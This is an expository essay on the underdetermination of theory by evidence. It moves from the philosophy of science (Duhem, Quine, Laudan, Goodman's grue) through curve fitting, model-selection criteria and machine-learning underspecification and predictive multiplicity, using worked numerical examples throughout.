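# Underdetermination of theory by evidence and rival consistent world-views

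## How evidence can leave a question open

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence does not settle which of several incompatible claims to believe. Philosophers of science have discussed it for more than a century, mostly in relation to physics, but it also arises in everyday life. *Underdetermination in Science*, the first chapter of a Cambridge University Press book on ethics, gives the example of someone who comes home to an open balcony door. She may have forgotten to close it, the wind may have blown it open, or her partner may be back early, and the open door is consistent with all three.

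A set of beliefs can be consistent and still be false, so checking beliefs against one another is no substitute for checking them against the world. This matters for recent machine learning work in which researchers try to sort statements into true and false using only a language model's internal representations and the requirement that the labels not contradict one another.

### A ten-dollar puzzle

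The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces the subject with a textbook puzzle. A shopper spends $10 on apples and oranges. Apples cost $1 each and oranges cost $2. Six oranges would cost $12, so the shopper did not buy six oranges. If the bag holds at least one of each fruit, four purchases remain possible:

- one orange and eight apples
- two oranges and six apples
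- three oranges and four apples
- four oranges and two apples

(Without the assumption that the shopper bought some of each, ten apples or five oranges would do as well.)

Whether evidence is sufficient depends on the question, and the same evidence does settle some other questions. The shopper spent an even number of dollars on oranges, which leaves an even number for apples, so the shopper cannot have bought five or seven apples.

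A *statement* is a sentence that is either true or false. The *evidence* is the set of statements that everyone in the discussion takes as known, which here are the prices and the total. A *theory* is a claim, or a set of claims, that someone offers to account for the evidence, such as "one orange and eight apples". A *labelling* assigns true or false to each statement in a given list, and a *world-view* is a labelling of every statement under consideration. A *constraint* is a rule that forbids some combinations of labels, such as "true" for both a statement and its negation. A world-view is *consistent* if it violates none of the stated constraints, but it can still label some statements wrongly.

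Suppose the shopper in fact bought two oranges and six apples, and a friend who has seen only the receipt considers four statements:

- The shopper spent $10.
- The shopper bought exactly one orange.
- The shopper bought exactly eight apples.
- The shopper bought more apples than oranges.

The friend labels all four statements true. One orange and eight apples do cost $10, and eight is more than one, so the labels fit both the price list and the arithmetic. This world-view is consistent, but two of its four labels are wrong. A second friend labels the statement about eight apples false and the other three true. This world-view is inconsistent, because a $10 purchase with exactly one orange must include eight apples, but it has only one wrong label. Consistency is therefore not a reliable sign of being closer to the truth, at least if closeness is measured by the number of correct labels.

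Different accounts do not raise the problem if they are compatible. A weather report in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit can give different numbers without disagreeing. Explanations at different levels can also be true together, as many philosophers think a psychological and a physiological account of the same action can be. *Underdetermination in Science* therefore makes it a condition that the theories cannot all be true. The four purchases meet this condition, since nobody can have bought exactly one orange and exactly two. It is harder to tell whether scientific theories meet it, because an ingenious translation might show that two apparent rivals make the same claims in different words.

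### Rival theories and failed predictions

The modern discussion of underdetermination goes back to Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher who discussed it at length in a 1906 book, and to the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who in 1951 extended it from physics to all human knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither carefully distinguished two different problems.

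One is *contrastive underdetermination*, in which the same evidence supports two or more rival theories equally well. The receipt and the four purchases are an example, at least for someone who knows nothing else about the shopper.

The other, *holist underdetermination*, arises when a prediction fails. Suppose the friend hypothesizes that the shopper bought two oranges and six apples. The friend predicts eight pieces of fruit in the bag, looks inside and counts seven. The hypothesis may be wrong, since three oranges and four apples also cost $10 and make seven pieces. But the prediction also depended on the assumptions that the shopper ate nothing on the way home, that nothing fell out, and that this was the right bag. Philosophers call such background claims *auxiliary assumptions*. The failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or some auxiliary assumption is false, without showing which.

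Contrastive underdetermination concerns which theories a body of evidence supports, while holist underdetermination concerns which belief to give up when a body of beliefs runs into trouble. Either can occur without the other. If the shopper had spent $3 and bought at least one of each fruit, the only purchase that would fit is one apple and one orange. But if the bag then held only an apple, the friend still wouldn't know whether to doubt the receipt, the prices or the assumption that the shopper hadn't eaten any of the fruit. Conversely, if the friend became certain that the hypothesis of two oranges was the mistake, that alone wouldn't show whether the shopper had bought one, three or four.

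There is some disagreement over how deep the distinction goes. *Underdetermination in Science* treats holism mainly as one way of arguing that rival theories exist, and not necessarily as the source of a separate kind of underdetermination. The reasoning is that people who repair the same theory in different places may end up with incompatible theories, and choosing between those is again a contrastive problem. The distinction is still useful in practice because the remedies differ. In the holist case it helps to test the auxiliary assumptions one at a time, for example by asking the shopper about the walk home, while a contrastive tie calls for an observation about which the rival theories make different predictions.

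### Whether more evidence would help

In the fruit puzzle, the four purchases contain nine, eight, seven and six pieces of fruit, so an accurate count of an untouched bag would decide between them. Philosophers usually call this kind of underdetermination *transient*, meaning that the evidence at hand does not settle the question but further evidence would. Underdetermination is *permanent* if no possible evidence would settle the question.

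Cosmology had a temporary case of underdetermination in the early 1950s, when there were two worked-out theories of an expanding universe. In the Steady State theory, the universe looks broadly the same at all times and in all places, while in the Big Bang theory it has been changing since some initial state. Ferreira, Wolf and Read (2025), in *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology*, describe both theories as "to some extent, mathematically complete" and the choice between them at that time as a matter of opinion. By the mid-1960s, astronomers had counted radio sources at different distances, detected a faint background radiation at about 3 kelvin, and measured more helium than stars could plausibly have made. These observations fitted the Big Bang theory and were grossly inconsistent with the Steady State theory, in which no one had found a mathematical fault.

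Ferreira and colleagues doubt that present-day cosmologists will be as lucky. One of their cases is inflation, a hypothetical burst of accelerated expansion in the very early universe. Physicists usually attribute inflation to a field and want to know its potential, the function that gives the field's energy at each value. Observations bear on only a short stretch of the potential and yield a handful of well-measured numbers. One influential catalogue listed 118 candidate theories of inflation. A recent update lists 283, many of which remain viable.

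Whether such a case is permanent depends partly on the definition. Wolf and Read (2025), in *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*, call underdetermination *strong* when theories agree exactly on everything observable, and *permanent* when their predictions differ, but by amounts that can be made as small as one likes. Their examples include two models of the field that might be driving the universe's present accelerated expansion. The models can come arbitrarily close on the quantities that cosmologists measure, but over times comparable to the lifespan of the universe, one leads to an abrupt collapse, while in the other the acceleration quietly ends. Other authors use "permanent" more broadly, for any choice that all present and future data would leave open.

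A question can also stay open forever without being permanently underdetermined in either sense. If the shopper's household has eaten the fruit and nobody remembers what was in the bag, it may be impossible to find out how many oranges there were. But a count on the day would have revealed the number, so the obstacle is lost evidence, not a lack of possible evidence. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, sets such cases aside as merely "de facto" underdetermination and addresses the much stronger thesis that every theory has rivals which all possible evidence confirms equally well. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, use the word "underdetermination" only where the evidence is inescapably insufficient for a responsible choice. By that standard the ten-dollar puzzle would count as missing information, not underdetermination.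 The broader usage is more convenient, provided one says each time which kind is meant.

### Three grades of the claim

Even with those distinctions, "evidence underdetermines theory" can be a modest claim or an extreme one. The philosopher Larry Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990), separated three theses that often share this name. In the definitions below, a theory *entails* the evidence if the evidence must be true whenever the theory is, and rivals are theories that cannot both be true.

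- The deductive thesis, which Laudan also calls Humean after David Hume: for any finite body of evidence there are indefinitely many mutually incompatible theories, each of which entails that evidence.
- The nonuniqueness thesis: for any theory, and any body of evidence that supports it, there is at least one rival that the evidence supports equally well.
- The egalitarian thesis: the evidence supports every theory as well as it supports any of that theory's rivals.

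The deductive thesis is so easy to prove that Laudan leaves out the arguments. In one short proof, E is the evidence, for instance the shopper's receipt. One theory is "E, and light travels through a vacuum at exactly one metre per second". Another replaces one metre with two, another with three, and so on without end. Each theory entails E, because a conjunction entails each of its parts. No two of them can both be true, because light in a vacuum has only one speed. So infinitely many incompatible theories entail the receipt. They are silly theories, but the thesis requires only that they entail the evidence.

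Laudan distinguishes four relations a theory may have to the evidence: it may be compatible with it, entail it, explain it, or be supported by it. "Paris is in France" is compatible with a receipt but entails nothing about it. A theory can entail the evidence without explaining it, since every statement entails itself but none explains itself. It can also entail the evidence without gaining much credibility from it, for instance if someone built the theory from that evidence. Some creationists hold that God made the earth in 4004 BCE and gave it the appearance of great age. In principle, this view can entail every observation that standard geology entails, but *Underdetermination in Science* remarks that no scientist would conclude that the observations confirm the two equally.

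Probability theory makes the gap between entailment and support exact. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a theory T after one learns the evidence E is

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E).

If T entails E, then P(E | T) = 1, and the right-hand side reduces to P(T) / P(E). So if two theories both entail E, the evidence leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Suppose the shopper's habits made a purchase of one orange three times as probable as a purchase of four. Both fit the receipt perfectly, so one orange is still three times as probable as four after the friend reads it. Laudan's more general version is that Bayesians who start with different probabilities for two theories must end with different ones, even if exactly the same observations confirm both.

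"Support" has more than one meaning. The receipt multiplies the probability of every theory that entails it by the same factor, 1 / P(E). If we measure support by that factor alone, the receipt supports all four purchases equally, and the nonuniqueness thesis follows almost immediately. Laudan's notion of support is fuller, closer to how much reason there is, all things considered, to accept the theory. On that notion, showing that a rival entails the evidence is only the first step in showing that it is as well supported.

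The deductive thesis also fails to imply the egalitarian one because "indefinitely many" does not mean "all". There are infinitely many even numbers, but seven is not one of them. Likewise, endlessly many theories can entail the receipt while six oranges at $2 each remain incompatible with it. The nonuniqueness thesis does not close this gap either, since two theories can tie for best supported while others have less support. An exact tie between two theories of the earth's shape, for example, would not make a flat earth a contender again. Laudan notes that if the egalitarian thesis were correct, the flat-earth hypothesis would be as sound as the hypothesis that the earth is a slightly flattened sphere.

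## Many curves through the same data points

Laudan's deductive thesis has a mathematical counterpart in curve fitting, where the rivals are easy to write down and disagree about the next measurement. Suppose someone measures a quantity y at four values of x and gets the points (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). The line y = x passes through all four. So does every curve of the form

y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3),

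whatever number c stands for, because at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 one of the factors is zero and the added term vanishes. At x = 4 the factors are 4, 3, 2 and 1, whose product is 24, so the curve predicts 4 + 24c.

| c | Prediction at x = 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 28 |
| −1 | −20 |
| −1/6 | 0 |

Setting c = (t − 4)/24 makes the curve pass through any chosen value t at x = 4. Even with a small c, the curve and the line differ greatly far from the data. At x = 100, the line gives 100, while the curve with c = 0.01 gives about 941,000.

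A fifth measurement at x = 4 would fix the value of c. But adding multiples of x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) to the resulting curve gives other curves that fit all five points and can take any value at x = 5. The same construction works for any finite set of points with different x values x₁, …, xₙ. Exactly one polynomial p of degree n − 1 or less passes through them all, and p(x) + c·(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) passes through them for every c. At any new x, c can be chosen to give any prediction.

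The uniqueness of p suggests a way to choose among the curves, but it needs a restriction that does not come from the points themselves. If we allow only polynomials of degree three or less, the four points determine the answer, y = x.

### What noise adds

Measurements contain errors, so the true curve will usually miss the data points by a little. The candidates therefore include all the curves that pass near the points as well as those that pass through them, and a perfect fit is a poor guide to which curve is true.

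Suppose the truth is y = x, but the readings at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 0.9, 2.1 and 2.9, each off by 0.1. The cubic that passes through all four predicts 2.5 at x = 4, where the true value is 4, so its error is fifteen times that of any single reading. The best-fitting straight line, y = 0.06 + 0.96x, passes through none of the readings but predicts 3.9.

The reason is visible in the cubic's prediction at x = 4, which works out as 4 times the fourth reading, minus 6 times the third, plus 4 times the second, minus the first. Errors in the readings enter with those multipliers. I chose the pattern of errors above to be the worst for the cubic, but random errors also favour the line. If the errors are independent with standard deviation s, the cubic's prediction has a standard deviation of about 8.3s and the line's about 1.2s. A flexible curve has enough freedom to follow the noise, which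 statisticians call *overfitting*. (There are exceptions: some very large neural networks fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well.)

### Akaike's criterion

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a result that puts a price on flexibility. It applies to *families* of curves, such as all straight lines y = a + bx. The numbers a and b are *adjustable parameters*, which the investigator sets by fitting the data. Akaike's criterion, or AIC, gives each family the score

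AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability (for continuous measurements, the probability density) of the observed data according to the family's best-fitting curve. The lowest score wins.

If the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation σ, then −2 ln L is, apart from a constant that is the same for every family, the sum of the squared misses divided by σ². With σ = 0.1, the noisy readings give these scores:

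| Family | k | Squared misses ÷ σ² | AIC (without the constant) | Prediction at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal lines | 1 | 464 | 466 | 1.5 |
| Straight lines | 2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Parabolas | 3 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| Cubics | 4 | 0 | 8 | 2.5 |

Straight lines come out best, though with four points their lead over cubics is slim. (The best parabola here happens to be a straight line, so its extra parameter buys nothing.)

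Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought this result into philosophy with *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). They argued that data can support a conclusion about what form a fitted curve should take, because we can use the data to estimate how accurately each family of curves will predict. The traditional view was that data do not indicate the form, so prior probabilities, simplicity or a background theory must settle it.

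The best-fitting curve in a family is chosen to match the data at hand, including their noise, so its fit overstates how well it will do on new data from the same source. Akaike showed that the overstatement in ln L is about k on average, where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Subtracting k corrects for it, and multiplying the result by −2 gives AIC. A family with fewer parameters gets a smaller penalty because it overfits less, which requires no appeal to elegance.

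Norton, in a later book chapter, *Simplicity in Model Selection*, calls this "quite a revelation" for philosophers, who had tended to think that only a high order of insight could judge simplicity. But simplicity can mean more than having few adjustable parameters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* also mentions positing fewer entities or causes, making fewer extraneous assumptions and giving a more unified explanation. Forster and Sober thought their approach helped explain the value of unification as well. A theory that uses one parameter where two separate theories need two receives a smaller penalty.

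AIC assumes that the new data come from the same process as the old, measured over the same range of x. So it can justify using straight lines to predict further readings between 0 and 3, but it does not strictly cover the prediction at x = 4. Outside special cases such as the one in the table, the proof also needs a large sample and families whose parameters the data can determine, and many neural networks do not meet that last condition. A low score does not mean that a family is true. If straight lines are correct and parabolas only add a useless parameter, AIC still picks parabolas about 16% of the time, however much data there is.

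The score also has a loophole, which philosophers call the subfamily problem. A single curve counts as a family with one member and no adjustable parameters. Treated as its own family, the particular cubic that passes through the four noisy readings has no misses and k = 0, so its score is 0, better than anything in the table. The natural reply is that whoever wrote down that cubic after seeing the readings in effect adjusted four numbers, so the penalty for k = 0 is too small. I think the reply is right, but it relies on how the investigator arrived at the family, and that information is not in the data points.

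### Marginal likelihoods and short descriptions

Bayesians compare families by their *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the data D given the family M as a whole:

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ.

Here θ stands for the adjustable parameters, and P(θ | M) is the probability of each setting before anyone sees the data. The marginal likelihood averages over all the curves in the family, whereas AIC starts from the best one. A flexible family spreads its probability over many possible outcomes, so it usually gives less to the one that occurs.

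Two families of curves can be compared on the same four points from (0,0) to (3,3), without noise. One family contains only the line y = x. The other contains 101 curves of the form above, with c chosen so that their predictions at x = 4 are the whole numbers from −46 to 54, all equally probable in advance. Every curve in both families passes through the four points, so both marginal likelihoods are 1 and the data don't change the relative probability of the two families. If a fifth reading, at x = 4, is 4, the line's odds improve by a factor of 101, because that outcome had probability 1 under the line and 1/101 under the larger family. A reading of 28 would rule out the line.

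An ordinary flexible family, such as all polynomials of degree four, would have lost support earlier, because most of its curves miss the first four points. The family of 101 curves avoids this loss because someone chose its curves to pass through those points.

Marginal likelihoods depend on the probabilities assigned to the curves within each family. If the larger family had contained 1,001 equally probable curves through the same four points, each with a different prediction at x = 4, a fifth reading of 4 would have favoured the line by 1,001 to 1, even though the family's best curve would have fitted the five points just as well as before. A common approximation, the Bayesian information criterion, avoids stating these probabilities by replacing Akaike's 2k with k ln n, where n is the number of data points. Under standard conditions, with enough data, it picks the simplest family that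 contains the truth, if any of the families considered contains it. For someone who accepts the prior probabilities, the marginal likelihood justifies a conclusion about which family is more probably true, which AIC isn't designed to do.

The *minimum description length* principle, due to Jorma Rissanen, replaces probabilities with the length of a message. It picks the hypothesis that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and then the data with its help. A *bit* is the information that halves the number of remaining possibilities, so saying which of 101 values c has takes about 6.7 bits. Reporting the line y = x saves those bits, which breaks the tie on the first four points. The principle is in effect a Bayesian prior in another notation, since a code of n bits corresponds to a probability of 2 to the power −n. The length of a description also depends on the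 vocabulary, a difficulty Nelson Goodman made famous.

Even so, a preference for short descriptions has a justification that does not assume the world is simple. There are only about a million descriptions of 20 bits, too few for one of them to be likely to match a thousand random examples well by luck. In the usual form of the theorem, if a hypothesis takes b bits and m examples come independently from the same source as future cases, then with 95% probability its future error rate exceeds its error rate on the examples by at most

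√((b ln 2 + ln 20) / 2m).

For m = 1,000, that is about 9 percentage points for a 20-bit hypothesis and 27 for a 200-bit one. The theorem holds for any coding scheme fixed before seeing the data, however odd. It supports trusting a short hypothesis that fits the data, but it does not guarantee that one exists.

### No free lunch, and inductive bias

Each of these rules needs an assumption from outside the data. The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in 1996, shows that in one precise sense every rule needs one.

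Suppose a learner has seen the answers to four of ten yes-or-no cases. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of answers to the other six. Whatever the learner predicts, exactly one of these sets makes all six predictions right, six make five of them right, and so on down to the one that makes them all wrong. Averaged over the 64 sets, every learner gets three out of six right, so a learner that expects the unseen cases to resemble the seen ones does no better than one that expects the opposite.

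The theorem is compatible with one learning method beating another on every problem people actually meet, such as recognising faces or predicting tides, so it does not show that all methods are equally good in practice. The average gives all 64 completions equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the four known answers carry no information about the other six. Nobody could learn anything in such a world. Nearly all its completions have no pattern, whereas the problems people meet are full of patterns. Whatever language we use, fewer than one in a thousand of the possible answer sheets for a long list of cases has a description more than ten bits shorter than the sheet itself.

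The theorem shows that a learner needs an *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. Examples are a limit on the degree of a polynomial and a penalty for parameters.

The bias can also be an accident of the training procedure. Suppose a model predicts w₁a + w₂b from two inputs a and b, and its only training example has a = b = 1 and the answer 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, and here it always changes both by the same amount. Starting from weights of 0 and 0, it ends at 1 and 1. Starting from 3 and 0, it ends at 2.5 and −0.5. For a new case with a = 1 and b = 0, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.5, only because their training started from different weights.

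### Underspecified training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this also happens in practical systems. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data (examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training). These models can behave very differently when conditions change.

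They distinguish this from cases where using the wrong pattern improves a model's score on the training data. For example, a system for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had made around lesions they judged cancerous. A model that ignored the marks would have scored worse on the training data. In an underspecified problem, a model with the desired behaviour scores as well as the others, but the training procedure does not favour it over them.

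Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how long they remain infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so only that difference can be estimated from the data. The rate is 0.2 per day with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days, and also with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Yet the model predicts that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the same model they then fitted, so the problem was not caused by using the wrong model. Their forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting started. Epidemiologists address this with other evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

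Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, differed only in the random seed used to train them. They all got about 75.9% right on the usual test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did better on the usual test were not noticeably better on the pixelated images. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary test images and for 51% of a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings.

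The group found similar variation in the language model BERT. They trained it from scratch five times, then adapted each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The correlation between their choices and the share of women in each occupation varied much more, from 0.26 to 0.51, and was almost unrelated to accuracy.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. Ten models for classifying skin conditions varied more in accuracy within certain skin types than overall, but the researchers found that chance could explain most of the extra variation, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. The image and language results are stronger evidence, though the systems are several generations old.

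### Equally accurate models that disagree

Much of the later work studies the whole set of models that do nearly as well as the best one. Researchers call it the *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. If 𝓛(f) is the average error of model f, the set contains every f for which

𝓛(f) ≤ 𝓛* + ε,

where 𝓛* is the lowest error any model in the class achieves and ε is a tolerance. Some definitions use a satisfactory reference model in place of the best one, as *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) does. The choice of ε is a judgement about what counts as equally good, and a larger ε can only enlarge the set.

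Disagreement among models in the set can matter a great deal to the person they are judging. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) mentions a loan applicant whom one model would reject and another, equally accurate, would approve. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term *ambiguity* for one measure of this disagreement, the share of held-out cases on which the models in the set do not all give the same answer.

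Recent measurements of how often similarly accurate models disagree vary widely. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to assess whether inmates will reoffend. They trained simple scoring models on past releases, collected 78 with similar accuracy, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78.

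That is much more agreement than accuracy alone guarantees. Singh and Castillo derive the lowest possible average agreement for a set of models with a given error rate, which is reached when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the people. For a large set of models that are each wrong about 30% of the time, their formula gives roughly 58%. The actual models weighted the inmates' characteristics quite differently but tended to make mistakes about the same people. They disagreed mainly about people close to the cut-off between the two predictions. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, such as not allowing any model to raise someone's risk score because of progress in rehabilitation, may have increased the agreement.

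In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found much more disagreement in forecasting. They trained 19 types of neural network on 11 datasets, with different random seeds and settings, and kept the models whose validation error was within 5% of the best. Of 173 such models for the price of Bitcoin, 75 predicted a rise over the following week and 98 predicted a fall. For electricity demand in Queensland, 165 of 332 models predicted that the peak would come the same evening, and 167 the following morning. Across the datasets, at about 80% of forecast steps, at least one model predicted an increase and another a decrease.

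The 80% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because only one model in a pool of hundreds has to differ from the rest. At a typical step, about 20% of the models differed from the majority, ranging from 8% for a collection of US economic series to 41% for exchange rates. Bitcoin is also a poor example of equally good models, because even the best one had an average error 2.67 times that of the naive benchmark forecast. It is unsurprising that such inaccurate models predicted different directions. The Queensland split is better evidence, since the forecasts for Australian electricity demand were much more accurate.

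It is hard to say how much of the difference between the two studies comes from the subject and how much from the choice of models. Albini and colleagues compared many kinds of network and filtered them only by average error, while Singh and Castillo used one simple kind of model and imposed further conditions. Narrowing the pool this way tends to increase agreement whether or not the conditions are right, so agreement among the remaining models is not by itself a sign that they are correct.

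Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk score for people on whom the 78 models disagreed, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. On their test data, this wrongly flagged 28% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for a single model of the same kind. It also missed 31% of the people who did reoffend, compared with 17% for the single model.

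## Goodman's riddle and labellings that agree on every checked case

Every rule for choosing among curves needs a vocabulary to describe them, and the American philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented word, "grue", to show that changing the vocabulary can change the prediction. Shottenkirk (2009), in *The Effects of Goodman's Nominalist Constructionalism on his Epistemology*, quotes the definition from Goodman's book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. The word applies to "all things examined before t just in case they are green" and to other things "just in case they are blue", where t is any fixed time and "just in case" means "if and only if".

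If t is the start of 2030, a green emerald examined in 1990 is grue, and so is a blue emerald first examined in 2031. A green emerald first examined in 2031 is not grue. A stone does not have to change colour to be grue, though readers often think it does, and Goodman had to correct them.

Suppose that people examined thousands of emeralds before 2030 and found every one green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both entail that these stones are green, so the observations leave the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities unchanged. Yet an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is.

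Goodman was challenging the natural idea that a generalization gains support from its instances. In *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, t is the present moment, so the disagreement already concerns the next emerald. Goodman also defined a word that does not involve blue, "grund", which applies to things examined before t that are green and to other things that are round. The same green stones are instances of "all emeralds are grund", which implies that the next emerald is round. If a generalization gains support from its instances, then with a suitable word those stones can support any prediction, just as a suitable c can send a curve through any value at x = 4.

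David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities create habits of expectation, but that these habits prove nothing about the future. Goodman replied that only some regularities create such habits. In a lecture, he pointed out that every word his audience had heard so far came before the lecture's final sentence, and said he hoped this did not lead anyone to expect the same of every word to come. He called a predicate *projectible* if we can properly extend it from examined cases to new ones. His riddle is why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not.

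### A language in which "green" mentions a time

An obvious reply is that "grue" has a date hidden in it and "green" does not. Goodman answered with a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t just in case they are blue and to other things just in case they are green. The two pairs of words are then related as follows:

| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
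| Green thing | grue | bleen |
| Blue thing | bleen | grue |

Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" in those terms. A thing is green if it is grue and someone examined it before 2030, or if it is bleen and nobody did. For this person, the definition of "green" is the one that contains a date.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne looked for the difference between "green" and "grue" in how people apply the words. We can see that a stone is green without knowing the date or the stone's history, but to tell whether it is grue we need to know whether it falls under the "before t" clause. Swinburne concluded that when the two words lead to conflicting predictions, we should trust the one we can apply without such knowledge. This asymmetry is real for creatures with eyes like ours, but it gives no reason why emeralds in 2031 should conform to the words we find easiest to apply.

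Rudolf Carnap tentatively suggested that purely qualitative properties are projectible and purely positional ones are not. His system started from a list of basic predicates, and a speaker of the other language would put "grue" on that list.

### Entrenchment and natural kinds

Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*. People have often used "green" to predict new cases and hardly ever used "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict about new cases, Goodman's rule is to choose the one with the better entrenched predicate.

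Past predictive success cannot distinguish "green" from "grue". Whenever someone correctly predicted that the next emerald would be green, a prediction that it would be grue would also have been correct. The only difference is that people made the first prediction and not the second. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which compares Goodman's problem with one in machine learning, notes that this record "might reflect an arbitrary historical contingency". If our ancestors had talked of grue things, following the same rule would lead us to expect blue emeralds in 2031.

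Goodman thought that even the rules of deduction are justified only by their agreement with the inferences we accept, so he thought a theory of induction need only describe good practice accurately. This position is coherent, but it gives us no reason to think that the favoured prediction will come true.

Quine proposed that "green" is projectible because green emeralds form a *natural kind*, a group whose members are alike in a way that matters for prediction, and grue emeralds do not. It is hard to say what counts as alike. Defining a kind as a set whose members all resemble one another more than any outsider resembles all of them is too broad. Goodman's counterexample is the set of things that have at least two of the three properties red, round and wooden. Any two members share at least one of these properties. An outsider has at most one, so it shares none with some member, as a red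 metal cube shares none with a brown wooden ball. The set therefore meets the definition, although we would not ordinarily call it a kind.

Quine explained why our sense of similarity works, though he did not think we could define kinds and similarity without circularity. He thought people inherit much of this sense, and that natural selection would have favoured those whose sense of similarity led to correct expectations. This is plausible for colours and foods, but natural selection has acted only on past cases. An animal that expected edible leaves to be grue would have eaten the same leaves before 2030 as one that expected them to be green, so its mistaken expectations would not yet have harmed it.

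### Simplicity and the way the sample arose

Which hypothesis is simpler depends on the language used to state it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses a version of the riddle in which the emeralds themselves change from green to blue at the start of 2030. In our language, "all emeralds are green" is shorter than the hypothesis that they change. In a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", the hypothesis that they change is just "all emeralds are grue", and ours becomes the longer "all emeralds are grue before 2030, and then bleen afterwards".

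Counting the alternatives does not break the symmetry either. We could argue that "green until some date, then blue" covers about 3,650 hypotheses in a single decade, one for each day, so each deserves only a small share of the probability. But a speaker of the other language could argue the same about "grue until some date, then bleen", and our "all emeralds are green" is the member of that family whose date is the start of 2030.

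The 2011 essay concludes that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should not be surprised when their predictions fail. That is true, but the observations made before 2030 are the same whichever concepts fit the world afterwards.

Even if someone could justify a ban on words that mention dates, it would not rule out every rival hypothesis. The rival curves through four points involve no dates, yet they give different values for the fifth point. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, likewise argues that an answer for "grue" alone does not solve the riddle. He identifies Goodman's projectible sentences with the models that scientists call the state of the art.

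It helps more to ask how people found their emeralds. Suppose there are 1,000 emeralds and miners have dug up 100, all green. If all emeralds are grue in Goodman's original sense, 100 are green and 900 are blue, and the miners happened to find exactly the green ones. If they dug at random, the probability of that is about 1 in 6 × 10¹³⁹. The grue hypothesis still gives the observations a probability of 1, but only because it includes the coincidence. Anyone who thinks the miners' choice had nothing to do with colour should therefore have given the hypothesis a tiny probability from the start.

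This argument requires that every emerald could have been in the sample, so it does not work against the version in which emeralds change colour. Nobody in 2026 can observe what colour an emerald will be in 2031, and if all emeralds turn blue in 2030, it is no coincidence that every emerald seen before then was green. Emeralds owe their colour to traces of chromium or vanadium, and we have good reason to expect green emeralds if we expect these elements to go on absorbing the same light. But that expectation projects the elements' past behaviour into the future, and this projection has grue-like rivals too.

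### Counting the labellings

Many more than two hypotheses fit the observations, because each unexamined emerald could be green or blue, whatever colour the others are. Similarly, if someone has correctly checked m out of N statements, the other N − m can take any combination of true and false labels, so 2^(N−m) labellings agree on every checked case.

With 100 statements and 20 checks, 2⁸⁰ labellings, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, agree on every checked case. One is correct about all 100 statements. Another, the counterpart of "grue", is right about the 20 checked statements and wrong about the other 80. About 32 billion, or roughly one in 37 trillion, are right about at least 72 of the 80 unchecked statements.

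Each check supplies one bit. The 20 checks reduce the original 2¹⁰⁰ by a factor of about a million and leave 80 bits missing. Even 99 checks would leave two labellings. (These figures treat the statements as unconnected. Constraints between them would remove some labellings.)

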